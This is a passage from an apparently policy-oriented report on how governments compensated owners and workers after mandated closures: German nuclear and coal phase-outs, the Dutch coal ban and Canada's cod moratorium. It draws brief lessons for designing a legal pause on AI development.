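RWE and Vattenfall were together left with about 81 to 88 TWh they could not use, roughly what one reactor generates in eight and a half years. In theory they could have sold the surplus, but the only possible buyers were E.ON and EnBW. Those two could not have taken all of it, and with so little competition they could largely have set the price. The judges therefore considered only what each company could use at its own plants.

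RWE's shortfall came mostly from Mülheim-Kärlich's allowance, which had never been attached to a working plant. Vattenfall's came mostly from Krümmel, which the law closed at once, after only 27.4 years of operation. The other plants all got roughly their 32 years. The judges rejected the argument that Vattenfall was to blame for its own shortfall because Krümmel had been out of service for long periods. The 2002 law had set no deadline, so operators were free to use their allowances slowly. And no one had identified a current safety defect that would explain why Krümmel had to close immediately when Grafenrheinfeld, an older plant, could run until the end of 2015.

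This unequal treatment strengthened the two companies' case. It is also the kind of singling out that Michelman thought most demoralizing.

The operators' case was also stronger because the allowances were compensation for the licences they had lost in 2002. Those licences had no time limit and covered plants that the operators had largely paid for themselves. The government had also guaranteed that plants meeting the safety rules could run undisturbed until their allowances were used up. RWE had an especially good claim to the Mülheim-Kärlich allowance because it had given up a lawsuit to get it. The state had subsidised nuclear power heavily for decades, but the judges held that this did not make the plants any less the companies' property.

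The judges said that when parliament passes a transitional rule to protect people who relied on the old law, it can't cut that rule short just because its political view of the risk has changed. To end the rule early, it must also expect serious harm to important public interests if the rule stays in force. This is a much stricter test than the one the judges applied to the 2010 extension.

Parliament could not meet it, because the shortfall would benefit the public so little. The two companies' shortfall was equivalent to eight and a half reactor-years of output, out of about 262 that the 2002 law had allowed the whole industry. Parliament could also have avoided the problem by arranging the closing dates differently, without keeping any plant open beyond 2022.

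### Money spent because of the extension

Parliament could cancel the 2010 extension without compensating the companies for lost profits, but it could not ignore what they had spent because of the extension. Suppose an operator bought a €20 million turbine part that it needed only if its reactor ran for 12 more years. The cancellation would leave it with a useless part and without 12 years of expected profit. Under the ruling, it would have no claim for the profit but would deserve some settlement for the part, because parliament had encouraged such purchases and operators did not have to expect a reversal before the next election. RWE, for example, argued that without the extension it would have shut its Biblis A reactor by mid-2011 and invested nothing more in it.

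This protection covered investments made between 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the ministry announced the moratorium. The governing parties had declared in October 2009 that they intended to extend the plants' lives, and they had introduced the bill in September 2010, but companies that invest on the strength of a declaration or a bill do so at their own risk. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), starts the period on 8 December 2010, but the judgment itself gives the October date.

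These limits reduce the overinvestment that a promised refund can encourage. Under the German rule, a firm can't recover money it spends after the government announces a halt. But a firm that foresees the halt might still spend too much before the announcement.

The judges also prohibited double compensation. Suppose an operator spends €30 million on equipment it needs to use up its 2002 allowance, and the electricity would have earned it €100 million before subtracting that expense. If the reactor has to close first and the state pays €100 million for the lost electricity, the operator is €70 million ahead, the same as if the reactor had kept running. Another €30 million for the equipment would leave it better off than without the closure. Investments connected with the 2002 allowances therefore needed no separate compensation.

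Under the ruling, parliament did not have to compensate the companies for their full loss. For the unused 2002 allowances, it could let the companies run some plants for longer, ensure they could sell their surplus on reasonable terms, or pay them. Any payment had to be adequate but could be less than the electricity was worth. For the wasted investments, parliament could also choose between granting extra operating time and paying money.

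The companies had also agreed in January 2011 to pay part of their extra profits into a climate fund, with some payments due in advance. The judges did not count these payments as wasted investments and said the companies would first have to seek any refund under the contract.

### What the court did not order

The ruling allowed the operators to seek only "limited damages", as Steitz and Eckert (2016) report in *German utilities set for compensation after court win on nuclear*. People often summarise it, however, as an order to compensate the operators for the nuclear phase-out. That article's headline gives this impression, as does World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim*. Jochen Stay, an anti-nuclear campaigner writing in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik (2017), blamed the news agencies, which had sent out their first reports within minutes,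 while the judges took about two hours to read out their reasons. The German agency dpa reported that the companies were entitled to compensation for the phase-out, and shares in E.ON and RWE rose sharply.

The companies had not challenged the 2002 decision to end nuclear power. The judges approved fixed closing dates in principle and allowed the 2010 allowances to be cancelled without compensation. They said the law's defects affected only "marginal" parts of the scheme, so they left it in force and gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to repair it. They did not set an amount of compensation or require that the remedy for the unused allowances be money.

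The order on legal costs is a rough guide to how much the companies won. The government had to reimburse a third of RWE's and Vattenfall's expenses and a quarter of E.ON's. Measured in electricity, the companies won even less. The judges required relief for less than 5% of the roughly 1,890 TWh that the law took away, counting both the cancelled extension and the 2002 allowances that two companies couldn't use.

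The likely payments therefore shrank. The companies had demanded about €19 billion before the ruling, according to *Germany's constitutional court backs speedy nuclear exit* (Wehrmann, 2016). Patrick Graichen, then director of the energy think tank Agora Energiewende, now expected €1 billion to €2 billion at most, and Stay expected less than €1 billion. Parliament took years to settle the matter. According to a Bundestag research note, it still had to remedy the violations after a further ruling in September 2020.

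The companies' reactions offer some evidence about whether they saw the closures as legitimate. Wehrmann reported that RWE said the ruling would not affect Germany's nuclear exit, and that E.ON said it was ready for "constructive negotiations" about implementing it. By then both were arguing about money rather than whether the plants should close. But they had just lost most of their case in the country's highest court, so they may have been resigned to the closures without thinking them legitimate.

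### A promise made by law

The 2002 and 2010 allowances covered the same reactors and gave the same permission to generate electricity. Parliament could cancel the 2010 allowances without compensation because they had been a gift, but it had to make up for the lost 2002 allowances because they had been part of a bargain. The 2002 promise therefore gave the companies their strongest claim. It is harder to tell whether the promise would have been enough by itself, because the two companies that won relief had also been treated unequally. E.ON and EnBW had received the same promise but lost none of the electricity it covered.

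The companies could rely on the promise because parliament had made it law. An environment ministry declaration about the Biblis A reactor was attached to the agreement of 2000, and the Federal Constitutional Court had remarked in 2002 that no sensible person would rely on that declaration. In 2016 the court held that this remark did not weaken the companies' claim to their allowances, because the claim rested on the act that parliament passed after the agreement.

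German constitutional law binds only Germany, but the court's reasoning is useful for anyone designing a standby AI pause. A developer that builds a data centre after parliament has passed a pause law knows that a halt may come, so it could hardly claim that it had relied on operating without interruption. It would have a better claim if parliament had just passed a law encouraging it to build, as had happened for the operators who upgraded their reactors in the winter of 2010–11. A court might not treat AI as the same class of hazard as nuclear power. But a test showing that a model had a dangerous ability would be a stronger reason for a halt than the German parliament had in 2011, when it had learned almost nothing new about Germany's reactors.

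A law promising AI developers payment if they are ordered to halt would put them in much the same position as the operators after 2002. In a country with similar rules, a later parliament could not cancel the promise merely because voters had changed their minds. That would reassure developers, because many of the Americans surveyed about coal were willing to break such a promise. But Germany had promised its operators continued production, so it owed them something when it wanted them to stop sooner. A government that promises AI developers only money can order a halt whenever the danger requires one without breaking its word.

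## What Germany paid for closing nuclear and coal plants

In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court gave parliament until June 2018 to address the losses of RWE and Vattenfall, but the companies and the government did not agree on compensation until 2021. By then Germany had also decided to close its coal plants, and this time it offered the owners money from the start.

### The failed law of 2018

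Parliament passed its first corrective law in the summer of 2018. According to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*, the law provided for up to €1 billion in compensation, and the companies would not have learned the exact amounts until 2023. Vattenfall went back to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in September 2020 that the law had never taken effect.

The law was to take effect once the European Commission, which polices subsidies in the EU, either approved the payments or issued a binding statement that they needed no approval. The Commission did neither, but its competition department sent an informal letter saying it assumed Germany didn't have to apply for approval. Based on this letter, the environment ministry announced that the law was in force. The judges held that people must be able to tell from a law when their rights under it begin.

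The Federal Constitutional Court explained in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that the law would have been unconstitutional even if it had taken effect. It would have paid companies for unused electricity allowances only if they had first tried to sell them on adequate terms, but companies couldn't know beforehand which terms they had to accept. If E.ON made Vattenfall a low offer, Vattenfall could accept it and lose much of the allowances' value, or refuse and risk getting nothing from the state. The judges objected to this uncertainty, not to withholding money from a company that turns down a reasonable sale.

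The law was also unclear about plants with two owners. Vattenfall owned half of Krümmel and two-thirds of Brunsbüttel, and E.ON owned the rest, so the law limited each company's compensation to its share. But if E.ON had already used its half of Krümmel's allowance at other reactors, Vattenfall might have received money for only half of the remaining half. The judges said parliament could not leave the companies to sort this out among themselves.

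### The 2021 settlement

The government and the four operators announced a deal in March 2021. The table lists the government's payments in millions of euros, taken from the contract published by the federal environment ministry (BMU, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag*, 2021).

| Company | Unused electricity | Wasted investments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | 0 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20.0 | 880.4 |
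| EnBW | 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

Germany paid the same price, €33.22 per megawatt-hour (MWh), for all the unused electricity. RWE could no longer generate 25.9 million MWh, which came to €860.4 million at that price. BMU (2021) told a parliamentary committee that the price was an estimate of the profit a typical producer would have made. To calculate it, officials took average electricity prices, subtracted the costs of an actual nuclear plant, and converted the profits of different years into a single present value. After tax at 30%, the companies would keep €23.25 per MWh. The price already covered any interest for the years since 2011.

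Vattenfall's payment was more complicated, because E.ON could still use some of Vattenfall's allowance. E.ON refused to pay more than €13.92 per MWh and Vattenfall refused to take less, so E.ON bought 13 million MWh at that price and the government paid the remaining €19.30 per MWh, which cost taxpayers €251 million. Together with the government's payments, E.ON's €181 million brought Vattenfall's total to about €1.6 billion.

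E.ON's low offer supported the judges' doubts in 2016 about selling surplus allowances to so few buyers. The government valued the electricity at more than twice what the main buyer would pay. The ministry said it had paid no more than the constitution required, but a price based on lost profit looks close to full compensation, which the court had not demanded. The companies did less well on their wasted investments, receiving half of the roughly €280 million they had claimed.

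### Vattenfall's arbitration claim

Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, so unlike E.ON and RWE, it could bring a claim against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty. The treaty protects foreign investment in energy and allows investors to take governments to arbitration instead of national courts. Vattenfall filed its claim in May 2012 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank group. It sought €4.7 billion, according to the UN trade body UNCTAD.

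The arbitrators never decided whether Germany owed anything. The parties suspended the case in March 2021 as part of the settlement, and ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021) ended it in November. Each side paid its own lawyers and half the cost of the tribunal. Germany had spent €25.5 million on its defence by late April 2021, including €8.8 million on forensic accountants.

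The ministry insisted that the arbitration had not affected the amount of compensation. RWE, which had no treaty claim, got the same price per MWh as Vattenfall, which supports the ministry's account, but the arbitration could have raised the price for both. Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, argued that Vattenfall received "much too much". He thought it could hardly have expected more from winning the arbitration, because investors usually inflate such claims. Vattenfall's chief executive, Anna Borg, quoted by S&P Global, called the deal a "conservative implementation" of the German rulings and welcomed the end of costly disputes.

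To end the disputes, the government required each company to take steps to withdraw its lawsuits before it could collect its money. The companies also gave up any further claims over the 2011 law, whether under German, EU or international law, and promised not to support anyone else's challenge to the new law. A company that went to arbitration over the settlement would have to repay everything with interest.

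### Damages for the three-month shutdown

The settlement didn't cover the operators' lawsuits over the March 2011 moratorium. Clean Energy Wire's *Legal disputes over the nuclear phase-out* put the claims at €235 million for RWE, €380 million for E.ON and €260 million for EnBW.

All three had obeyed the order at once, without any promise of compensation. RWE switched off its Biblis A reactor (Biblis B was already down for maintenance) and challenged the order in court within weeks. In February 2013, the highest administrative court in the state of Hesse ruled the order unlawful. World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful* reports that the state had not given RWE a proper chance to respond before issuing the order. The Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's appeals.

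EnBW had said publicly in April 2011 that it doubted the order was legal but would not contest it. It sued for damages in December 2014, after RWE's victory. The regional court in Bonn dismissed the claim in April 2016, even though it agreed that the order was unlawful. According to *EnBW* (Lang and Lang, 2016), the court found that the state had adopted other people's decision instead of making its own, and that a general reassessment of nuclear risk and the age of the reactors were not enough to show a specific danger.

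EnBW's claim failed because the victim of an unlawful order has to challenge it before claiming money, just as an owner has to challenge an excessive law first. The court said a prompt lawsuit would have suspended the order, so EnBW could have kept its reactors running and avoided the loss. Fear of losing customers or damaging its image did not excuse its failure to sue. EnBW also could not recover from the federal government, which had asked for the shutdown but had not issued the order.

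E.ON's claim failed in Hanover that July for the same reason. DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim* (2016) reports that E.ON replied that a lawsuit would still have left its reactors offline long enough to cause similar losses. This is plausible, since German authorities can often keep an order in force during a lawsuit by declaring it immediately enforceable, but E.ON had not tested this by suing.

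Even RWE had trouble getting the amount it wanted, because shutting eight reactors raised electricity prices and its other power stations earned more. If Biblis lost €230 million in sales and the rest of the company gained €100 million, for example, RWE's net loss would be €130 million. According to NERA, the consultancy Hesse hired to make this argument, the regional court in Essen accepted that such gains should be subtracted from the loss and proposed a settlement much closer to the state's figure than to RWE's. An AI developer could similarly earn more from its existing models during a pause if no rival could release a better one.

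The case ended without a judgment on damages. In December 2016 the operators offered to drop about 20 lawsuits over the moratorium, which DW's *Insincere offer from nuclear utilities?* (2016) valued at €800 million. The offer was part of a larger deal in which the operators paid about €23.6 billion into a state fund and the government took over responsibility for storing their nuclear waste.

A firm that receives a halt order in Germany should therefore obey and sue at the same time, as RWE did. Obeying without suing and claiming compensation later is the worst choice for recovering its losses. The rule sensibly stops companies from letting avoidable losses pile up at public expense, but it also penalises firms that cooperate in a safety scare and encourages every careful legal department to challenge the order immediately.

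If a lawsuit automatically suspended an order under a standby AI pause, a developer could continue training a dangerous model while the court considered the case. A pause law could instead keep the order in force during litigation and let firms that comply reserve their claims with a simple written notice.

### Lignite contracts

Germany's coal law of July 2020 required the country to stop generating electricity from coal by 2038. For lignite, the soft brown coal that power companies mine next to their plants, the government negotiated with the two main operators. It agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG, which runs the plants in eastern Germany, up to €1.75 billion. In return, the companies accepted closing dates for their plants and waived their right to sue over the phase-out, including through treaty arbitration.

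The European Commission was not bound by a private waiver, and in March 2021 it opened an in-depth investigation into whether the payments were an unlawful subsidy. In 2022 RWE agreed to leave coal by 2030, eight years early, for the same €2.6 billion. Germany then sent the Commission a new calculation of the profits RWE would lose. In December 2023 the Commission concluded that the payment was state aid, because it gave RWE an advantage, but approved it. It found that the plants were profitable and, according to DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023), that the aid would allow them to close. The profits RWE was giving up were worth more than the payment. RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023) says the company will receive the money in instalments by 2030.

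The EU did not clear LEAG's compensation until November 2025. The payment covers the extra fixed costs of closing early, including support for employees, and some forgone profit. Particle.news' *EU Clears Up to €1.75 Billion in German Aid to Leag* puts the fixed part at about €1.2 billion, for restoring the mines and for agreed social measures. LEAG will get up to €550 million more only if it turns out that its plants would have made money after their closing dates.

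### Hard-coal auctions

Owners of hard-coal plants had to compete for payment in auctions. For each auction, the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, announced how much capacity it wanted to close and the highest price it would pay. Each owner bid the sum per megawatt (MW) it would accept to stop burning coal for electricity, and winners received the amount they had bid.

The regulator ranked the bids by their price per tonne of annual carbon dioxide emissions saved, with the lowest first. Suppose one owner bids €60,000 per MW for a plant that emitted 3,000 tonnes per MW each year, and another bids €40,000 per MW for a plant that emitted 1,000 tonnes per MW. The bids come to €20 and €40 per tonne, so the €60,000 bid wins.

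In the first auction, in September 2020, the regulator wanted to close 4,000 MW and set a ceiling of €165,000 per MW. It accepted 11 bids for a total of 4,788 MW, at prices from €6,047 to €150,000 per MW. The average was €66,259, so the round cost about €317 million. Paying every winner the ceiling price would have cost €790 million.

The winners included Moorburg, a 1,600 MW plant in Hamburg that Vattenfall had opened only in 2015 at a cost of about €3 billion. The regulator did not publish individual bids, but at the average price Moorburg would have received €106 million, less than 4% of its construction cost. If Vattenfall bid near the average, it probably didn't expect to earn much by keeping the plant open.

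The law discouraged owners from holding out for more because the ceiling on bids fell over time to €89,000, and plants that never won an auction faced forced closure without compensation. But the auctions kept prices down only when enough owners took part. Some later rounds attracted fewer bids than the regulator wanted, and an owner who expects that can safely bid close to the ceiling. The auctions also did not prevent all litigation. Before the first round, STEAG, a hard-coal operator, unsuccessfully asked the Constitutional Court to intervene.

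### The Dutch coal ban

The Netherlands gave most of its coal plants a transition period instead of compensation. A law of December 2019 banned burning coal for electricity, but it let the newest plants continue until 1 January 2030 and then switch to another fuel, such as wood pellets. The exception was Hemweg, an old plant in Amsterdam that had to stop within weeks, and the government paid its owner, Vattenfall, €52.5 million.

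RWE and Uniper, another German energy company, had each opened a large Dutch coal plant only a few years earlier, and both sued. The district court in The Hague rejected their claims in November 2022. It accepted that the ban interfered with their property but found the burden fair, because the transition was long and the companies could have foreseen stricter climate policy when they invested.

RWE and Uniper had also started arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty. The Dutch government asked German courts to declare the cases inadmissible, since EU law does not allow an investor from one member state to take another member state to arbitration under the treaty. IISD's *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued* reports that a court in Cologne agreed, Germany's highest civil court upheld the decision, and RWE then dropped its case. Uniper had already dropped its case,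 as the German government required in return for rescuing the company during the 2022 gas crisis. No arbitrator ruled on whether ten years' notice was enough.

### Did Germany overpay for coal?

Critics of the lignite contracts said that Germany was paying owners to close plants that were already losing money. Prices in 2020 support this view. Wholesale electricity sold for about €30 per MWh. A lignite plant emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh, and a permit to emit a tonne cost about €25, which left about €5 for mining, wages and repairs. RWE had contracts that gave it better terms for some of its output, but a plant without such contracts was unlikely to stay open for long.

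Two years later, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed the average electricity price to about €235 per MWh, while permits cost around €80, so lignite had become very profitable. The Commission's finding that RWE was giving up more than €2.6 billion relied on the calculation Germany submitted in December 2022, near the height of the crisis. That finding does not show that the compensation was sensible when the government agreed to it.

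Defenders of the contracts reply that the money bought legal certainty. The nuclear dispute had led to ten years of litigation and a multibillion-euro treaty claim. In 2021 Germany also had reason to take treaty claims seriously. The tribunal in Vattenfall's case had rejected Germany's objections to jurisdiction, and LEAG's owner, EPH, was Czech and could have brought a similar case. The German decision that ended RWE's case against the Netherlands came two years later.

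But this explains LEAG's payment better than RWE's. As a German company, RWE could not have used the treaty against Germany. It would have had to rely on the constitution, but coal plants had no legal promise like the nuclear operators' allowances. The 2020 law also gave many of them far more notice than the nuclear operators had received. RWE still got the larger sum, probably more because of mining regions and jobs than because Germany might have lost in court. The Netherlands had no lignite mines to close, so its government could take a harder line with less political damage.

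The hard-coal auctions and LEAG's final contract dealt better than RWE's fixed payment with the possibility that a plant was worthless. An owner with a failing plant had a reason to bid low in an auction, and LEAG is paid for lost profits only if it would have made some. Taxpayers would have owed RWE its €2.6 billion even if electricity prices had stayed at their 2020 level.

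## Income support during Canada's northern cod moratorium

Germany compensated a handful of energy companies. When Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, it paid tens of thousands of individual fishers and fish-plant workers. The government expected the closure to last two years but did not fully lift it until 2024. The weekly payments ended in 1998. (Amounts are in Canadian dollars.)

### The offer of July 1992

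Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Emery (1992), in *The Northern Cod Crisis*, estimated that about 31,000 jobs depended on them, directly or indirectly. By mid-1992 the government's scientific advisers thought the stock of fish old enough to spawn had fallen to about a tenth of its long-term average.

On 2 July John Crosbie, the federal fisheries minister, closed the fishery until the spring of 1994. He offered $225 a week for ten weeks to about 19,000 people who could not claim unemployment insurance, while officials worked out a longer plan. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan* (1992), he recognised a "moral obligation" to be fair to people who had lost their income "through no fault of their own".

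Crosbie spoke at a hotel in St. John's, while fishers watched from the ballroom next door. The fishers' union, FFAW, says the $225 payment was potentially half of what people would have received from unemployment insurance. Earle McCurdy, one of its leaders, later wrote that "all hell broke loose" when Crosbie announced the payment. A reporter who was in the room recalls in the Newfoundland Herald's *Northern Cod Moratorium* that fishermen tried to batter their way in and that Crosbie left under police escort.

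On 17 July the government raised its offer to as much as $406 a week for the whole closure. McCurdy thought the protest had worked, and the timing supports this, although officials had already promised a fuller plan within ten weeks. Protesters opposed the ban itself, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*, but the government changed only the payments.

### NCARP, the first programme

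The better offer became the Northern Cod Adjustment and Recovery Program (NCARP). About 28,000 fishers and plant workers were eligible, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Major Milestones*. Each received between $225 and $406 a week, depending on their average unemployment benefits over the previous three years.

Recipients had until the end of 1992 to choose an option. They could train for a more professional fishery or for other work, and those over 50 could retire early, with benefits until they turned 65. Fishers could also sell their licences back to the government. Anyone who chose none of these would drop to $225 a week in 1993, so a fisher entitled to $380 would lose about $8,000 a year. The programme helped owners maintain their idle boats, but Emery notes that it did not help with the loans they had taken out to prepare for the summer season.

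Past unemployment benefits were a natural basis for the payments because these workers already relied on them heavily. *The TAGS/HRDC Client Population*, a profile by Human Resources Development Canada, the federal employment department, gives median incomes for 1988 to 1991. Fishers made $3,223 a year from fishing, after expenses, and received $8,126 in unemployment benefits. Plant workers earned $7,236 in wages and received $5,532 in benefits.

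This method was quick but preserved old inequalities. Under the next programme, the median payment was $238 a week for plant workers and more than $360 for fishers. Among plant workers, 59% of women were in the lowest payment band, compared with 22% of men.

### TAGS and its budget

The cod kept declining after the closure. In December 1993 the government extended the moratorium indefinitely and suspended nearly all other cod fishing on the Atlantic coast. The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS) replaced NCARP in May 1994, with a budget of $1.9 billion over five years. It covered workers in five provinces who had depended on groundfish (cod and other species that live near the seabed).

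TAGS cut the NCARP rates by 6%, so payments ranged from $211 to $382 a week. People qualified through their work history in the groundfish industry, and three-quarters were entitled to between four and five years of support. Those who could claim unemployment insurance had to take it first, and TAGS topped it up if it was lower than their TAGS rate. At first every recipient also had to be "active", for example through counselling, training or community work.

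The government had planned for 30,000 recipients, but about 52,000 people applied and 40,025 qualified. Human Resources Development Canada's *Evaluation of The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS)* (1998) shows that the extra recipients raised the cost of income support and reduced the budget for training and other active measures. The original plan allotted $689 million to income support and $747 million to active measures. By the autumn of 1995, officials expected income support to cost $1.3 billion and had cut the active measures to $285 million.

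Even with only 30,000 recipients paid the median rate of $276 a week, the original budget of $689 million would have lasted about 83 weeks, less than a third of the programme's planned length. Officials must have expected many recipients to leave quickly, or to draw much of their income from unemployment insurance or the training budget.

In February 1995 the government stopped requiring most recipients to be active. In July 1996 it ended TAGS training. It had $400 million left for income support but expected to need $900 million by May 1999. Cuts to training and administration covered $330 million of the gap. To cover the other $170 million, the government decided to end the payments in 1998, a year earlier than promised.

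Denis Desautels, then Auditor General of Canada, criticised the planning of TAGS in testimony to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans (*Evidence*, 1997). He said that officials had forecast far too few recipients because their analysis was inadequate, and that the four organisations running TAGS had never agreed on who was responsible for what. They were also slow to identify who would have a place in the future fishery, so fishers and plant workers put off deciding what to do. He objected that income support had consumed money meant for restructuring the industry and helping people into other work, but he rejected press reports that he had found income support itself to be a mistake.

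### Income and calm

The payments largely replaced the income people had lost. Recipients' median annual income was $14,668 in the four years before the closure, $16,609 in 1992, and $14,721 in 1995. If these figures are not adjusted for inflation, as seems likely, recipients' purchasing power had fallen by roughly a tenth by 1995, which is still a small drop for people whose industry had shut down.

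About 3,500 people who had received NCARP payments lost their support at the end of 1994 because they did not fully qualify for TAGS. Their incomes fell, and 12% of them drew social assistance in 1995, whereas only 3% of all TAGS recipients had claimed it in 1992. The people who lost support may already have had weaker work records, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much the payments helped.

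Taxpayers would have supported many of these people anyway. An internal government study in 1996 put the net cost of the employment department's share of TAGS at $880 million, about half the $1.7 billion budgeted for it. The study subtracted extra tax revenue and savings on unemployment insurance and social assistance. It also subtracted $225 million that came from the department's existing budget, though this may not have been a real saving.

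Income support did not cover the wider losses in fishing towns. In late 1997 the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans visited 15 communities. Witnesses told the committee that TAGS let families who had depended on groundfish scrape by, while local businesses lost customers and received nothing. In one town, they said, a house that would normally sell for $80,000 might fetch $2,000 or $3,000. In Black Tickle, Labrador, some residents had to choose between food and heating oil.

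The payments probably also kept protests down, though the evidence is indirect. The employment department expected violent demonstrations and sit-ins when TAGS ended, and it spent $350,000 training officials to handle them. Witnesses found this insulting and said that none of their earlier demonstrations had involved violence, which is hard to reconcile with the scene at Crosbie's hotel.

### Few people left the industry

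The official evaluation is the best evidence on whether recipients moved to other work. Two consulting firms combined tax and benefit records with focus groups and three rounds of interviews with 2,709, 1,750 and 2,078 recipients. They also conducted 1,546 interviews with a comparison group of rural people who had claimed unemployment insurance. They stopped the second round early because the government announced the July 1996 cuts during it, and respondents became so angry that they answered every question negatively. The department then cancelled a planned in-depth study of what income support had achieved.

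The consultants counted people as having left the groundfish industry if other work paid them at least 80% of their previous earnings and they relied on unemployment insurance no more than before. For example, a deckhand who used to earn $10,000 a year counted as having left if he now earned $8,000 catching crab and his benefits had not risen. The table shows the position at the end of 1996.

| Position | People | Share of recipients |
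|---|---|---|
| Left groundfish for other fishing or fish processing | 9,595 | 24% |
| Left groundfish for work outside the fishing industry | 1,040 | 3% |
| Took early retirement | 1,492 | 4% |
| Had not left groundfish | About 27,900 | 70% |

After two and a half years of TAGS, only about one recipient in forty had moved to adequate work outside fishing. The number who had left for other work barely changed between 1995 and 1996. The consultants concluded that the great majority of recipients, including those who had found other work, could still return to groundfish if the industry reopened.

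Many TAGS managers thought the payments were generous enough, or lasted long enough, to discourage people from leaving. Inactive recipients got as much as active ones, so the programme gave them little financial reason to retrain. Recipients were also less likely than the comparison group to have jobs. But 73% of recipients had not finished high school, against 42% of the comparison group, and recipients were far more likely to report a lack of local jobs.

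Some figures suggest that long support wasn't the main thing keeping people in the industry. Only 11% of the people whose support expired in 1996 had found adequate work outside groundfish, compared with 30% of those entitled to support until 1998 or 1999. But fishers usually qualified for longer support than plant workers and could switch more easily to other species, so these figures don't settle the question either.

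People had good reasons to stay regardless of the payments. Half were 40 or older, and most lived in rural areas with high unemployment. Unionised plant workers had typically earned at least $10 an hour, while many of the available jobs paid close to the minimum wage. Fishers feared losing their licences if they took other work, and plant workers feared losing their seniority. Some employers encouraged workers to wait because they wanted to keep their workforce.

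Crab also made staying in the fishery more attractive. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Economic Impacts of the Cod Moratorium*, the province's catch was worth $277 million in 1990, and cod made up almost half of that. By 1995 the catch was worth $321 million with almost no cod, and snow crab brought in $181 million of it. The evaluation found that about 40% of the fishers on TAGS fished other species successfully and may not have needed support.

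### Buying back licences

The government also wanted to reduce the number of boats. Desautels told the committee that even before the crisis, the fleet could catch at least twice as much groundfish as was available. TAGS was supposed to help cut that capacity in half.

*Fisheries and Oceans Canada*, one of three chapters on the fishery that the Auditor General of Canada published in 1997, describes the licence buyouts. NCARP retired 876 licences for $24.8 million, or about $28,000 each. It first targeted inactive and part-time licences, which were presumably cheap because their owners caught little. TAGS retired 478 licences for $59.7 million, or about $125,000 each.

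The TAGS buyout worked much like Germany's hard-coal auctions, except that the government ranked bids by price per tonne of the owner's past catch. But sellers also had to give up their remaining income support. In October 1995, a fisher entitled to $382 a week until May 1999 had up to $71,000 still to come, so he had little reason to bid less than that, even if his licence was worth nothing. About 38% of the government's spending on the buyout replaced these future payments.

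Early retirement had the same problem. Only 333 fishers accepted it, and just 67 of them held groundfish licences. Others could get similar money by staying on TAGS, and they kept their licences in case the cod came back. The buyout and early retirement together removed 545 licences, although the target for the buyout alone was 2,000.

The design also favoured small boats. The Treasury Board, the cabinet body that controls federal spending, capped bids at $350,000 and required three-quarters of the accepted bids to come from vessels under 35 feet. This spread the buyouts across the fleet but made the boats with the largest catches less likely to be bought out. Witnesses told the committee that some sellers' boats, gear and other licences passed to fishers who remained. The federal government was also moving money from capacity reduction to income support. The fisheries department's share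 of the TAGS budget, which funded buyouts and early retirement, fell from about 15% to 5%, the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador reported.

The government also tried to decide which fishers belonged to a permanent "core". Its first criteria would have included about 6,200 licence holders and excluded 7,800. It relaxed them after objections and public protests, and by December 1996 the core had grown to 10,435. The number of groundfish licences fell 24% between 1993 and 1997, to 13,061, partly because the government cancelled nearly 2,000 inactive ones. But the remaining core included the people who had historically caught most of the fish.

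Over the following years, the industry shrank mainly on land. The number of plant workers in Newfoundland and Labrador fell from 25,160 in 1990 to 14,770 in 2001. The economist William Schrank found that many part-time fishers had left but that the number of full-time fishers had hardly changed.

### Compensation or adjustment aid

Government and fishers disagreed about what the money was for. TAGS had four official objectives, including restructuring the industry and helping people find other work. Income support was not one of them, although it took up most of the budget. Witnesses at the 1997 hearings said that the payments were compensation, not welfare, because the federal government had badly mismanaged the fishery. The FFAW provided training under TAGS but publicly took the same position.

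The fishers had a strong case for compensation. In January 1989 federal scientists suggested cutting the annual catch limit to 125,000 tonnes, but the minister set it at 235,000, partly to "minimize job losses". In 1990 an independent panel urgently recommended a further cut, but the government rejected the cut because of the hardship it would cause and kept the limit at 190,000 tonnes or more until December 1991. In his press release, Crosbie blamed the cod's decline mainly on "ecological factors", even though his scientific advisers had not identified any single main cause.

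Ministers had kept catch limits high partly to protect fishing jobs, so some of the people who later blamed them had benefited from those limits for a few years. Small-boat fishers could fairly reply that they had warned about the stock in the 1980s, while large trawlers were still making good catches. Foreign fleets also took an estimated 49,000 tonnes of northern cod in 1991, mostly in international waters that Canada did not control.

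The disagreement affected what people thought they were owed. Someone compensated for another party's mistake shouldn't have to take a literacy course to get the money, and can expect payments to continue for as long as the loss does, whereas a government providing aid can attach conditions and stop when the money runs out. Under the 1996 rules, TAGS recipients had to repay their support dollar for dollar once their total income passed $26,000 a year. Witnesses pointed out that ordinary unemployment claimants could earn $39,000 before repaying anything, and then repaid only 30% of the excess. This looked especially unfair to people who thought of the payments as damages.

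The payments therefore did little to persuade the people affected that the closure was legitimate. Witnesses resented having to beg for money and being portrayed as lazy. They had little confidence in the fisheries department or its science. They were also angry that foreign vessels could legally keep some cod caught while fishing for other species, when a local could be prosecuted for catching one for supper.

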